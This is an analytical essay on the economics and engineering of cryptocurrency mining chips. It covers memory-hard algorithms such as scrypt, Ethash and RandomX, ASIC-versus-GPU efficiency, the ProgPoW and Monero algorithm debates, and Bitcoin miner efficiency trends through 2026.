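These estimates are rough guesses by people who wanted Ethereum to adopt ProgPoW. The true figure for Bitcoin depends on which machines are compared. An Antminer S9 was about 3,000 times as energy-efficient as a Radeon 7970, partly because of its newer process node. Still, the estimates for CryptoNight and Ethash are fairly close to the performance of the machines that manufacturers later sold.

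### Why memory narrows the gap

The idea came from password security. Thieves who steal a file of hashed passwords can guess the passwords using custom chips that run many copies of the hash function at once. *Stronger Key Derivation via Sequential Memory-Hard Functions* (Percival, 2009) proposed using hash functions that need a lot of memory, so that each copy takes up more area and fewer copies fit on a chip.

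His function, scrypt, first hashes the input repeatedly and stores each of the N results in a table. It then uses its current value to choose an entry, combines the two, hashes the result, and repeats this N times. Each lookup depends on the one before, so there is no way to predict which entries will be needed, and a chip has to keep the table or recompute any entries it hasn't stored.

Percival calls an algorithm memory-hard if it uses almost as many memory locations as operations, meaning at least on the order of T^(1−ε) locations for T operations, where ε is small. He proved the stronger result for scrypt that running many processors in parallel can't substantially reduce the product of memory and time. Doubling scrypt's parameter N doubles both memory and time, so an attack with custom hardware costs four times as much.

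This argument is about chip area, which determines the purchase price. Ren and Devadas (2017), in *Bandwidth Hard Functions for ASIC Resistance*, pointed out that electricity may matter more, because a miner pays for it every day. They estimated the smallest energy advantage that an ASIC could have over a CPU when a function hashes every byte it fetches from memory:

ASIC advantage = (CPU memory energy + CPU hashing energy) ÷ (ASIC memory energy + ASIC hashing energy)

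Measured on a laptop processor, memory access used about 0.5 nanojoules per byte and SHA-256 used about 30. Published estimates for an ASIC were 0.3 for memory access and, from the specifications of the Antminer S9, 0.0012 for hashing. The ASIC's energy advantage is therefore 25,000 times for plain SHA-256. If each byte hashed also requires a byte of memory access, the advantage falls to 30.5 ÷ 0.3012, or about 100 times.

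Most of the remaining gap comes from the CPU's inefficient hashing. Intel's processors contain a built-in circuit for AES, a standard encryption method, which uses only 1.5 nanojoules per byte. With AES in place of SHA-256, the ASIC's advantage falls to a factor of about 7. If only memory access used energy, the advantage would be 1.7. A calculation therefore resists ASICs best when it uses most of its energy on memory access and does its remaining work on circuits that ordinary chips already have.

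This helps explain why Equihash did badly in the table despite needing far more memory than CryptoNight. The paper *Equihash* argued that memory takes up so much chip area that ASICs would be only slightly better than ordinary computers. But Equihash's 150 MB is small enough to fit on a chip, and custom circuits can do its sorting and comparing very quickly.

### Litecoin's memory setting was too small

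Litecoin launched in October 2011 with scrypt as its mining calculation. Its version of scrypt uses a table of 1,024 entries of 128 bytes each, or 128 kB in total. A small table is convenient because every computer on the network has to run scrypt to check a new block. But a table this small also fits entirely on an ASIC, next to the arithmetic circuits. Ren and Devadas calculate that off-chip memory access dominates scrypt's energy use only when scrypt needs a few hundred times as much memory as the ASIC can hold on the chip.

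A designer can shrink the memory further by storing only every fourth entry. The chip then needs 32 kB, but on average it has to redo 1.5 hashes per lookup to rebuild the entry it needs. The total rises from 2,048 hashes to 3,584, so the chip does 1.75 times the work with a quarter of the memory. This can be a good trade because ASICs hash efficiently. Percival's proof rules out much larger savings as the table grows, but it allows constant-factor savings like this one.

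Litecoin was mined on graphics cards for a little over two years, and demand from its miners contributed to a shortage of high-end cards in late 2013. ASICs arrived in 2014. Litecoin's memory requirement reduced their advantage. In a later model, the cost gain from ASICs is 155 times for Litecoin, compared with 1,057 times for Bitcoin. The Litecoin figure is well below ProgPoW's estimate of 1,000, but still far too large for graphics cards to compete.

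The fault was in the setting, not in scrypt itself. *Scrypt is Maximally Memory-Hard* (Alwen, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proved that scrypt is about as memory-hard as a function can be.

### Ethereum's Ethash and its ASICs

Ethereum launched in 2015 with a mining calculation that used a data set too large for any chip of the time to hold in its own memory. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*, the software derives a seed from the block number, expands it into a cache, and generates the data set from the cache. Miners keep the whole data set in memory, while anyone checking a block can regenerate the few parts they need from the cache. The data set changes every few days and grows over time, so a machine with too little memory eventually can't mine.

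Computing each hash requires 64 reads of 128 bytes from the data set. Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel*, which describes an FPGA design, explains that the result of each read determines the address of the next. A chip working on a single hash would therefore spend most of its time waiting for data. The FPGA instead works on a batch of hashes and starts the next read for all of them together. This keeps the memory busy, so memory bandwidth limits the hash rate.

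We can check this with a graphics card. One hash reads 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. The memory on Nvidia's RTX 3060 Ti delivers 448 billion bytes per second, enough for 55 million hashes per second (MH/s). Miners got about 60 MH/s by running the memory above its rated speed, so the card's arithmetic units had almost no effect on the hash rate.

The table below compares how much electricity graphics cards and ASICs use per million hashes, in joules per megahash (J/MH). The ASIC figures are the manufacturers' ratings, and the graphics card figures are typical of what miners achieved after tuning their cards.

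| Machine | Type | On sale from | Speed | Power | J/MH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Radeon RX 580 | GPU | 2017 | 30 MH/s | 120 W | 4.0 |
| Bitmain Antminer E3 | ASIC | 2018 | 180 MH/s | 800 W | 4.4 |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 Ti | GPU | 2020 | 60 MH/s | 120 W | 2.0 |
| Innosilicon A11 Pro | ASIC | 2021 | 1,500 MH/s | 2,350 W | 1.6 |
| Bitmain Antminer E9 | ASIC | 2022 | 2,400 MH/s | 1,920 W | 0.8 |

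Bitmain's first Ethereum ASIC was no more energy-efficient than a well-tuned graphics card, although it cost much less than the six cards it replaced. Innosilicon's machine was about 1.3 times as efficient as the RTX 3060 Ti, and the E9 was 2.5 times as efficient. The ASICs' real advantage was somewhat larger because the GPU figures leave out the power used by the rest of the computer. It took seven years for an ASIC to get this far ahead, whereas the first Bitcoin ASICs were more than 30 times as efficient as a Radeon 7970.

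The E9 also shows that the energy needed to access memory isn't fixed. At its rated speed, it reads nearly 20 trillion bytes per second, as much as 44 RTX 3060 Tis, and the whole machine uses about 0.1 nanojoules per byte. That is a third of what Ren and Devadas assumed for an ASIC's memory alone. A design from another manufacturer, Linzhi, suggests how this is possible. *[Glean] What Is Memory-Hard* (2021) describes how Linzhi divided the data set among 72 units, each with its own share of the memory and the logic to work out the next address. This shortens the distance the data has to travel.

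### Why Ethereum didn't adopt ProgPoW

The ProgPoW proposal suggested that ASICs might already make up 40% of Ethereum's network. To counter them, it uses the parts of a GPU that Ethash left idle. It doubles each read to 256 bytes and adds random arithmetic and reads from a small, fast cache. The sequence of arithmetic changes every ten blocks, or about two minutes, so a chip has to be programmable. An ASIC designer could still remove the display circuits and the floating-point units, but would gain only 10% to 20%.

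Ethereum's developers argued about ProgPoW for more than a year. On Ethereum Magicians, a forum for developers, someone moved to reject it unless it passed an audit. In another thread, *EIP-ProgPoW*, a critic objected that ProgPoW takes a seed of only 64 bits from a hash of the block header and nonce, which is few enough bits for an attacker to search. The critic also regretted that most of ProgPoW's authors were anonymous.

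People also disagreed about who gets to change a currency. Core developers agreed in February 2020 to go ahead with ProgPoW, and opponents published a petition within days. FXStreet's *Ethereum community is not warming up to Programmatic Proof of Work ProgPoW* (2020) reports that more than 70 people signed it, objecting that such a major change lacked broad support. Sharecast's *ProgPow Is Dead, Long Live ProgPow* reports that the developers then dropped the proposal. Ethereum was planning to stop mining altogether, which made a contentious change harder to justify.

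In March 2021, *EIP-3372* (mineruniter969, 2021) proposed a smaller change, new constants for Ethash that would have disabled the existing ASICs, but it also stalled. *ECIP 1070* (Khoury, 2019) proposed ProgPoW for Ethereum Classic, a separate currency that split from Ethereum in 2016, but Ethereum Classic rejected it too.

### Monero changes its calculation

The developers of Monero, a currency designed for private payments, were much more willing to change its mining calculation. The original one, CryptoNight, used 2 MB of memory, about as much as a CPU core could keep in its cache. In March 2018 Bitmain announced an ASIC for it, the Antminer X3, which it rated at 550 W. According to Overclock3D's *BITMAIN has created a CryptoNight mining ASIC*, the X3 matched 146 Radeon RX Vega 64 graphics cards and cost $11,999. If each card drew about 200 W, the 146 cards would have used about 29 kW,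 making the X3 roughly 53 times as efficient, very close to the ProgPoW proposal's estimate of 50.

In February, Monero's *PoW change and key reuse* (2018) had already set out the developers' plan to modify CryptoNight at each of its twice-yearly scheduled updates. The changes would be slight, so that miners with ordinary hardware would only need new software, but an ASIC with the old version wired in would produce useless results. One developer warned buyers that the X3 wouldn't work on Monero. Finance Magnates' *Outrage as Bitmain Introduces ASIC to Mine Monero* reports that Bitmain cut the price for existing customers from $7,600 to $3,000. The first update took effect on 6 April.

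In CoinDesk's *Crypto Kill Switch*, another developer said that the Monero team did "not mind manufacturers losing money" and doubted that any would try again soon. The schedule was hard to beat, since even ASICMiner's exceptionally fast project had taken seven months and Monero's changes were six months apart. A manufacturer could have made a more flexible chip, but only by giving up some of the specialization that made the chip worth building.

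But frequent updates are a burden for everyone who runs the software, and in November 2019 Monero switched to a calculation that needed fewer of them. *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that a currency that wants to resist ASICs has to use whatever a CPU does better than a hypothetical ASIC. A CPU's main strength is that it can run any program, so the new calculation, RandomX, generates random programs and makes the miner run them.

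The RandomX design document describes each program as a loop of 256 random instructions, which the software translates into the CPU's own machine code. The instructions use most of the expensive parts of a modern processor, including its floating-point units, its caches and its ability to run several instructions at once. To keep miners from skipping programs that run slowly on their hardware, RandomX chains several programs together. The output of each program determines the next, so a miner who gives up partway through the chain loses the work already done.

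RandomX also depends on memory. Each hash requires 16,384 random reads from a data set of about 2 GB. Each independent section of an ordinary memory chip can handle about 25 million random reads per second, so it can support only around 1,500 hashes per second, however fast the processor is.

These choices shut out GPUs as well as the old ASICs. CoinCalculators' *RandomX Algorithm* gives about 22,000 hashes per second for AMD's Ryzen 9 5950X, a desktop CPU, and 5,500 for Nvidia's much more expensive RTX 4090.

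It took almost four years for a specialized machine to go on sale. ASIC Miner Value's *Bitmain Antminer X5 (212kh/s)* gives the machine's release date as September 2023 and its power draw as 1,350 W, or 6.4 joules per thousand hashes (J/kH). AMD rates the Ryzen at 105 W, which gives 4.8 J/kH for the processor alone. A whole computer drawing 200 W would use 9.1 J/kH. The X5 was therefore about 0.75 times as efficient as a 2020 CPU counted alone, and 1.4 times as efficient as the whole computer.

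Bitmain advertises the successor, the Antminer X9, at $5,600, with a speed of a million hashes per second and an energy use of 2.47 J/kH. At those figures it is roughly two to four times as efficient as the same Ryzen, though some of this gain probably comes from newer transistors. The vendor Million Miner claims that one X9 replaces about 100 high-end desktop CPUs, but at the Ryzen's speed it replaces only 45. The vendor also says the machine uses custom processor cores based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. If so, Bitmain got around RandomX by building a stripped-down but still programmable processor.

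Monero's developers have responded with a new version, RandomX 2.0, according to CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure*. This is a risk for buyers of the X9. WhatToMine estimates that the machine makes a profit of $18.73 a day with electricity at 10 cents per kWh. At that rate, it needs about 300 days to recover its price. A programmable chip might still work after the calculation changes, but its owner can't count on it staying competitive.

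### What happened when Ethereum stopped mining

In September 2022 Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake, in which participants put up coins as a deposit and can lose them for cheating. The largest market for GPU mining disappeared in a day. Miners had spent an estimated $15 billion on graphics cards in the boom that began in 2021, and many now had no profitable use for them.

Sales of new cards fell, and Nvidia's gaming revenue, which included many cards that ended up with miners, was 51% lower in the quarter to October 2022 than a year earlier. This was partly because of Ethereum's exit, but cryptocurrency prices had also fallen since the spring, and retailers were working through excess stock. Miners had begun selling their used cards before the switch, which helped bring resale prices down from their highs during the boom.

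Owners of graphics cards took a loss, but they could sell their used cards to gamers or run other programs on them. In 2026 they could also mine a new currency, Pearl, whose calculation is based on matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI. Uko (2026), in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, reports that GPU rental prices rose 38% as Pearl grew. The 112 megawatt estimate works out to 350 W per card, exactly the rated power of an RTX 3090, so it is probably the number of cards multiplied by their rating rather than a measurement.

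An Ethash ASIC had no such alternatives. CoinCalculators' *Ethash Algorithm* lists Ethereum Classic, EthereumPoW and a few small offshoots as the currencies that still use Ethash or a close variant. Their rewards were far too small to support all the machines that had mined Ethereum. The E9, the most efficient of these machines, had gone on sale about two months before the switch, so its buyers had very little time to benefit from the efficiency they had paid for.

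### Two predictors of the payoff from specialization

An ASIC's advantage over a general chip depends largely on how much of the energy and time goes into fetching data that the ASIC can't keep close by. The advantage was a factor of thousands for Bitcoin, which needs almost no memory, and about 50 for CryptoNight, whose 2 MB fits on a chip. For Ethash, which needed gigabytes of external memory, even the best ASIC was only about 2.5 times as efficient as a tuned graphics card, or somewhat more if we count the rest of the computer. Equihash probably gave ASICs a larger advantage than CryptoNight did, even though it needed 75 times as much memory.

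How often a currency changes its algorithm determines how long a custom chip keeps its advantage, and so whether anyone can recover the cost of designing one. CryptoNight's twice-yearly updates removed a 53-fold advantage without making the calculation any more memory-hard. It also matters whether designers can predict the changes. RandomX runs a new program for every hash, but the rules for generating these programs stay the same, so Bitmain could design a processor around them. Even a good design can become worthless if those rules change or mining ends.

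These cases are few, and they differ in other ways too. Monero paid miners far less than Bitcoin, so manufacturers had less reason to spend heavily on a chip for it, which may partly explain the long wait for a RandomX machine. But market size can't explain why custom chips had only a small advantage on Ethash, because Ethereum was the second-largest cryptocurrency and two established manufacturers competed to build machines for it.

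## 2016 to 2026: slower efficiency gains and where they came from

The 2016 Antminer S9 used about 1/90 as much electricity per hash as the first Avalon had three and a half years earlier. The next tenfold gain in the efficiency of Bitcoin mining machines took almost ten years. Most of it came from better transistors, which mining companies buy from chip factories. Better circuit design contributed less, because the number of ways to compute one fixed function is limited.

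### Leading machines since the Antminer S9

The table below gives manufacturers' ratings for leading machines. The dates show when each machine began to ship or went on sale, because manufacturers often announce machines long before customers can get them. Bitmain, for example, presented its S23 series in May 2025, but that September TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Launches SEALMINER A3 as Bitcoin Mining Arms Race Shifts to Manufacturers* (2025) reported that shipping wouldn't start until the first quarter of 2026.

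| Machine | Date | Cooling | J/TH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitmain Antminer S9 | June 2016 | air | 98 |
| Bitmain Antminer S19 Pro | May 2020 | air | 29.5 |
| Bitmain Antminer S19 XP | July 2022 | air | 21.5 |
| Bitmain Antminer S21 | early 2024 | air | 17.5 |
| Bitmain Antminer S21 XP | late 2024 | air | 13.5 |
| Bitmain Antminer S21 XP Hydro | late 2024 | water | 12 |
| Bitmain Antminer S23 Hydro | early 2026 | water | 9.5 |
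| Bitdeer SEALMINER A4 Pro Air | April 2026 | air | 10.9 |
| Bitdeer SEALMINER A4 Ultra Hydro | April 2026 | water | 9.45 |

The S9 is a fair starting point because it was typical of the best machines of its time. Hashrate Index's *Bitmain Antminer S9 (11.5TH)* lists a June 2016 release and an efficiency of 98 J/TH, and Bitcoinist lists the same efficiency for a faster version. The blogger mrb, who estimated Bitcoin's electricity use from the chips then on the market, put the best of them at about 100 J/TH and a chip from the manufacturer Canaan at 150 J/TH.

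At the other end of the table, two machines are effectively tied. Bitdeer (2026) rates the A4 Ultra Hydro at 9.45 J/TH, plus or minus 5%, so a buyer could receive anything from 9.0 to 9.9 J/TH. The S23 Hydro's 9.5 J/TH is near the middle of that range. Another manufacturer, Auradine, announced 9.8 J/TH machines in November 2025, but ForkLog found in April 2026 that buyers could only get its 17.5 to 19 J/TH models.

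Cooling complicates the comparison, because the S9 used fans while the most efficient machines of 2026 circulate water. Transistors leak some current even when switched off, and they leak more when hot, so a cooler chip wastes less electricity. Bitdeer's best air-cooled machine, the A4 Pro Air, uses 15% more electricity per hash than the Ultra Hydro. But water cooling doesn't always improve efficiency. The A4 Pro Hydro has the same 10.9 J/TH as the Pro Air, and Bitdeer uses the extra cooling to get 680 TH/s from one machine instead of 336.

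### A slowdown, not a plateau

We can compare the pace in different periods by calculating how long manufacturers took to halve the electricity used per hash:

halving time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(old J/TH ÷ new J/TH)

| Period | Change in J/TH | Months elapsed | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2016 | 9,100 to 98 | 41 | 6 months |
| June 2016 to April 2026, any cooling | 98 to 9.45 | 118 | 35 months |
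| June 2016 to April 2026, air only | 98 to 10.9 | 118 | 37 months |
| June 2016 to May 2020, air only | 98 to 29.5 | 47 | 27 months |
| May 2020 to July 2022, air only | 29.5 to 21.5 | 26 | 57 months |
| July 2022 to April 2026, air only | 21.5 to 10.9 | 45 | 46 months |

Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines* puts the first Avalon at 6,000 J/TH instead of 9,100, which gives an early halving time of seven months instead of six. Either way, hashes per joule more than tripled each year until 2016 and have grown by about 25% a year since then.

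Efficiency gains slowed again after 2020, which the average since 2016 doesn't show. Manufacturers halved energy use every 27 months until 2020, but only about every four years over the next six. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance writes that progress slowed but that manufacturers have made significant gains again since 2023. The table shows a slight recovery after July 2022, but it depends heavily on the release date of one machine, the S19 XP. If it had shipped three months earlier, the halving times before and after its release would have been 50 and 49 months.

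Efficiency gains slowed but did not stop, so miners still had a reason to replace working machines to save electricity. A miner who replaced an S19 Pro (29.5 J/TH) with an A4 Pro Air (10.9 J/TH) in 2026 would use 63% less electricity for the same number of hashes. This improvement is easy to miss on a chart that starts with the first ASICs and has a linear scale, because the drop takes up only 0.2% of the chart's height. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving covers the same distance, the line becomes less steep but keeps falling.

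### How far the installed fleet lags behind

The average machine in use is three to four years behind the best one on sale. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed mining firms in June 2024, their machines averaged 28.2 J/TH, slightly better than the S19 Pro of May 2020. J.P. Morgan estimated an average of 21.5 J/TH for the third quarter of 2025, the same as the rating of the S19 XP of July 2022.

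This lag is about as long as a machine's working life. Fidelity reports that mining machines usually last three or four years before newer models make them obsolete. The firms in the Cambridge survey expected to retire 11.1% of their hash rate in the second half of 2024. At that rate, replacing all of it would take four and a half years.

Efficiency also varied widely among the surveyed firms, from an average of 18.0 J/TH at the most efficient firm to 71.4 J/TH at the least efficient. The average across firms is 30.6 J/TH when each firm counts equally and 28.2 J/TH when firms are weighted by hash rate, so larger firms tended to have more efficient machines.

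Fleet efficiency can get worse for a while. According to Cambridge's model, the fleet used slightly more than 60 J/TH at the start of 2021, rising towards 70 within months before falling to 23.7 by the end of 2024. Bitcoin's rising price in early 2021 made older machines profitable to run again. The model may exaggerate the swing because it assumes that miners run whatever is profitable, without direct data on which machines are running.

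Over those four years as a whole, the fleet's energy use per hash halved about every three years. The network's hash rate rose by 455% and its electricity use by 111%. If efficiency had stayed the same, electricity use would have risen by 455% too.

### Separating transistors from design

*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) worked out how much of the improvement in several kinds of specialized chip came from better transistors and how much from better design. For example, if a new chip does four times as much work as an old one but has four times as many equally good transistors, none of the gain comes from better design.

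The two Princeton computer architects first collected the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and used them to model what any chip's transistors could achieve, whatever the chip was for. The model's inputs are the chip's process node, its area or number of transistors, its clock speed and the maximum power it is designed for. Published equations then give the speed, voltage and energy use of transistors at each node.

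Mining companies rarely disclose how many transistors their chips have, so the model estimates the number from the area and the node:

transistors = 4.99 billion × (area in mm² ÷ (node in nm)²)^0.877

A 100 mm² chip would have about 55 million transistors at 130 nm and 2.2 billion at 16 nm. Doubling a chip's area adds only 84% more transistors, because designers find it harder to fill a large chip completely.

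Large chips also can't always use all their transistors at once without overheating, so the model limits how many can be active within the power budget. In the model, an 800 mm² chip at 5 nm could do about 1,000 times as much work as a 25 mm² chip at 45 nm if power were unlimited, but only about 300 times as much with a limit of 800 W.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff then divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement that the model predicts from its transistors:

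specialization return = total gain ÷ gain from better and more numerous transistors

Mining machines contain different numbers of chips of different sizes, so Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared hashes per second per square millimetre of chip. This rose by a factor of 510 between the first 130 nm ASICs and the 16 nm chips of 2016. In their model, better transistors account for a factor of 307, which leaves a factor of 1.7 (510 ÷ 307) for design. Output per unit of area therefore doubled about nine times, and more than eight of those doublings came from better transistors. The design factor, which they call the specialization return, didn't improve in the last two years of the data. Another comparison in the paper gives similar results, with a total gain of almost 600 and a design factor of about 2.

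Specialization brought an enormous gain, most of which came at once with the switch from CPUs to ASICs. The best mining ASICs did about 600,000 times as much hashing per unit of area as an AMD Athlon 64, an early CPU. ASICs had improved by a factor of about 600 since they were introduced, so the first ones must already have been about 1,000 times better than the CPU, even on an old process.

### Energy gave designers more room

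Fuchs and Wentzlaff's results for energy are less consistent. The specialization return improved among the early 130 nm and 110 nm chips, then fell sharply because mining companies jumped from 110 nm to 28 nm in 15 months. Their first 28 nm designs used less energy than the old ones, but not as little as the better transistors should have allowed. The return improved again among the 28 nm and 16 nm chips. The drop fits what happened at HashFast and CoinTerra, whose 28 nm machines used more energy per hash than BitFury's 55 nm chip.

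The rushed designs could be improved substantially without moving to a newer node. Bitmain's S3 of mid-2014 and S7 of September 2015 both used 28 nm chips, but the S3 needed about 770 J/TH and the S7 about 250 J/TH, roughly a third as much. Bitdeer's *Bitcoin Mining Efficiency* (2024) also reports major gains at 28 nm and attributes them to full-custom design, which BitFury had already used at 55 nm.

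The factor of 1.7 is therefore a poor measure of how much designers improved energy efficiency. A chip that runs at low voltage saves energy but works more slowly, so it computes fewer hashes per unit of area. The model is also based on CPUs and GPUs, which rarely run at voltages as low as those in mining machines. But the big design gains of 2014 and 2015 didn't continue at the same pace. Fidelity reports that mining chips have kept mostly the same blueprint since 2014, and that the largest gains in the following decade came from improvements in manufacturing.

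### Graphics, video and neural networks

The pattern was much the same in other mature applications. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that specialized video-decoding chips had become up to 64 times as fast and 34 times as energy-efficient, but the best ones had a specialization return below 1, meaning that their designers made slightly worse use of the transistors than the designers of the oldest chip had.

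For graphics, Fuchs and Wentzlaff used GPU frame rates in 24 video games. Between 65 nm and 16 nm, frame rates rose by a factor of 13 to 16, while the specialization return rose by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6. GPU designers also tended to do worse when they first moved to a new node, then recover with later designs on it, much as mining companies did at 28 nm.

Neural networks on FPGAs, which are chips that can be rewired, were the exception. Researchers had run two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, on them. Between the worst and best designs, speed rose 24-fold for AlexNet and about 9-fold for VGG-16, and energy efficiency rose 14-fold and 7-fold. All the chips were made at 28 or 20 nm, so better transistors could explain only part of the gains, and the specialization return improved by up to a factor of 6. Some researchers had changed the calculation, for example by using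 a method that needs fewer multiplications. But the fastest designs were faster because they used more of the chip's resources, not because they had a better specialization return.

In a later article for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff describe a paradox behind these results. A calculation that never changes and splits easily into parallel parts is ideal for a specialized chip, but because it never changes, designers soon find the best ways to compute it and have little left to gain from better designs. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the same to happen with neural networks once the field matured. The evidence for this was thin, because their data covered only four years of work on FPGAs and the networks were still changing.

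### Why gains slowed after 16 nm

Mining chips improved so quickly before 2016 because mining companies could switch to better manufacturing processes that already existed. The first ASICs used processes that were about ten years old. Each move to a newer node gave the companies years of the chip industry's progress at once, and they went from 130 nm to 16 nm in less than four years. By then they were using nearly the newest process any chip company could buy, so they had to wait for the factories to develop the next one.

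We can roughly estimate how much of the later gain came from new nodes. TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer, has advertised energy savings at equal speed of about 35% from 16 to 10 nm, 40% from 10 to 7 nm, 30% from 7 to 5 nm and a third from 5 to 3 nm. Together these would cut energy use to about 18% of the 16 nm level (0.65 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.67), an efficiency gain of about 5.5 times. The best air-cooled machines became 9 times as efficient between 2016 and 2026, so everything else would have contributed a factor of about 1.6.

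This estimate assumes that the A4 has 3 nm chips, but Bitdeer says only that it uses "advanced process nodes". TSMC's advertised savings are for ordinary chips at ordinary voltages, so a mining chip might gain more or less. Still, design could have contributed half of the improvement only if better transistors saved much less than TSMC advertises.

### AsicBoost, a shortcut that works once

The best-known improvement to the mining calculation itself is AsicBoost, which saves about 20% of the work. Hanke (2016), in *AsicBoost A Speedup for Bitcoin Mining*, explains how he and Sergio Demian Lerner found work that miners were repeating unnecessarily.

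SHA-256 expands each 64-byte chunk of input into a list of 64 numbers, then mixes these numbers into its result one at a time. Miners already store the result for the first chunk of the block header, so each trial requires expanding and mixing only the second chunk, then doing the same for the second hash. Each of these four steps takes about the same amount of work.

The first of these expansions depends only on the header's second chunk. A miner can prepare several headers with the same second chunk but different first chunks, and the chip then does this expansion only once per nonce for all of them. The expansion is a quarter of the work, so sharing it among n headers saves 25% × (n − 1)/n of the total. That is 12.5% for two headers, 20% for five and 23.4% for sixteen, and it is always less than 25%.

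A miner can find suitable headers by rearranging the payments in a block until several versions have the same last four bytes in the hash that summarizes the payments. Changing unused bits in the first chunk of the header is much easier, if Bitcoin's rules allow it. Chip designers can then let several hashing circuits share one expansion circuit, which saves area and energy. Or they can give each hashing circuit its own expansion circuit that switches less often, which saves only energy.

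A 20% saving is about a third of a halving, or 11 months of progress at the average pace since 2016. AsicBoost could account for a factor of 1.25 out of the 1.6 that new nodes don't explain, if the A4's rating includes it and the S9's doesn't. Every manufacturer can use the method, but the gain comes only once. Hanke puts the combined gain from all earlier shortcuts at 7%, so there was probably little left to find.

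### Low voltage trades purchase price for electricity

Most of the remaining gain probably came from running chips at lower voltages. By the square rule, lowering a chip's voltage from 0.40 to 0.30 volts would cut the energy used per switch by 44%. But the chip would be slower, so the machine would need more chips to compute hashes at the same rate. Saving electricity this way is expensive, because chips make up around 70% to 75% of a machine's manufacturing cost, according to Bitdeer (2025) in a call with investors.

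There is also a limit to how far the voltage can usefully fall. Transistors leak current all the time, and a lower voltage slows the chip, so each hash takes longer and more energy leaks away during it. Below some voltage, this extra leakage outweighs the energy saved in switching the transistors.

A machine's J/TH therefore depends partly on what its buyers want. Buyers with expensive electricity may prefer to pay for more chips and run them slowly, while those with cheap electricity may prefer a cheaper, faster machine. A manufacturer can also advertise a very low figure by testing a chip at a voltage that would make a whole machine too expensive. Bitdeer reported 6 to 7 J/TH for its SEAL04 chip in a "low voltage, ultra power saving mode", but the A4 machines with SEAL04 chips use 9.45 to 10.9 J/TH.

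### Bitdeer's plan to reuse electric charge

In August 2024, Bitdeer planned to release machines that used 5 J/TH or less by the second half of 2025, which would have been three times as efficient as the best machines available at the time.

The plan relied on reusing electric charge. When a part of an ordinary chip switches on, it draws charge from the power supply, and when it switches off, it discards that charge. About half the chip is on at any moment, so its total charge stays roughly constant even though the chip keeps replacing it. Bitdeer wanted to move charge from the parts switching off to the parts switching on.

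According to Fidelity, Haris Basit, Bitdeer's chief strategy officer, said on a podcast in December 2024 that the company had solved the problem. He said the chip could use the same charge "four, five, six times", which would improve efficiency by 75% to 80%. If nothing were lost between uses, using charge four times would reduce the amount needed by 75%, and using it five times would reduce it by 80%. But a real chip loses some energy whenever it moves charge, and reuse wouldn't necessarily prevent leakage.

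The new design was also supposed to work on a process a couple of generations behind the newest. This would have made it easier for Bitdeer to get factory capacity and would have been strong evidence that mining companies could still make large gains through design alone.

Bitdeer's chips improved, but the new design didn't arrive. The SEAL03 chip reached 9.7 J/TH in tests in March 2025. TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Touts 9.7J/TH Efficiency in A3 Bitcoin Chip Tests* (2025) noted that Bitdeer had projected only 11 to 12 J/TH for the finished machine, about the same as Bitmain's S21 XP Hydro. Bitdeer pursued two designs for its next chip, SEAL04, to reduce the risk. In November 2025 it told investors that the first was ready for production early in 2026 but that the second, with the new architecture, was "significantly delayed". Basit explained that the second design was much harder to build than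 expected and required changes to chip-design software.

When the A4 went on sale in April 2026, Bitdeer said it had successfully fulfilled its roadmap. But the A4 used 9.45 J/TH, nearly twice as much electricity per hash as Bitdeer had promised in the roadmap, and Bitdeer didn't mention charge reuse in the announcement. The idea may still work, since Bitdeer said it remained confident in the technology. For now, the A4 is about as efficient as Bitmain's S23 Hydro, which gives no sign of a design breakthrough.

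### Mistaken forecasts in both directions

People predicted the end of rapid progress long before it came. In September 2014, CoinDesk warned that miners were "hitting the wall". Most mining companies were already using 28 nm or 20 nm chips, and large chips were difficult to cool. CoinDesk expected further optimization to cost more than moving to a new node and usually achieve less.

Less than two years before the S9, the best mining machines used about 700 J/TH. The S9 used a seventh of that, and the A4 Ultra Hydro uses about 1/74. Bitmain reduced energy per hash by a factor of 3.1 through improvements at 28 nm, from the S3 to the S7, but by a factor of only 2.6 when it moved to 16 nm, from the S7 to the S9. Optimization therefore reduced energy per hash more than the new node did.

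CoinDesk was right about the economics, though. The network's hash rate had grown about 200-fold in a year, while all miners together earned only about $1.8 million a day. They couldn't have kept buying machines at that rate without a large rise in bitcoin's price.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff made a more careful forecast in 2019. They assumed 5 nm would be the last process node and extrapolated the past relationship between transistors and efficiency in two ways. If gains continued in proportion to the physical improvement, a mining chip would eventually reach 82.1 billion hashes per joule, or 12 J/TH. If returns diminished, an assumption that fitted the energy data better, it would reach 24.4 billion, or 41 J/TH.

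The S19 Pro beat the more pessimistic figure in 2020 with 7 nm chips, before mining companies had reached 5 nm. The A4 has since beaten the optimistic figure too. There could still be a wall, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff were wrong about when transistors would stop improving, which their forecast depended on. Chip factories went past 5 nm, and by 2024 Bitdeer had made a 4 nm chip that achieved 18.1 J/TH in its first tests.

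Forecasts based on past trends had been too cautious, but by 2025 forecasts had become too optimistic because they relied on manufacturers' plans. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reproduced a projection from TheMinerMag, a mining publication, that new machines would average 5.5 J/TH by the fourth quarter of that year. The projection depended on manufacturers meeting their targets for chips still in development.

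### Future gains may need much more silicon

Wentzlaff returned to the subject in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026), this time focusing on the size and cost of chips. For decades, each new node let designers use more transistors without making chips bigger. Transistors are now shrinking more slowly, so designers who want the usual gain in performance will have to use more silicon.

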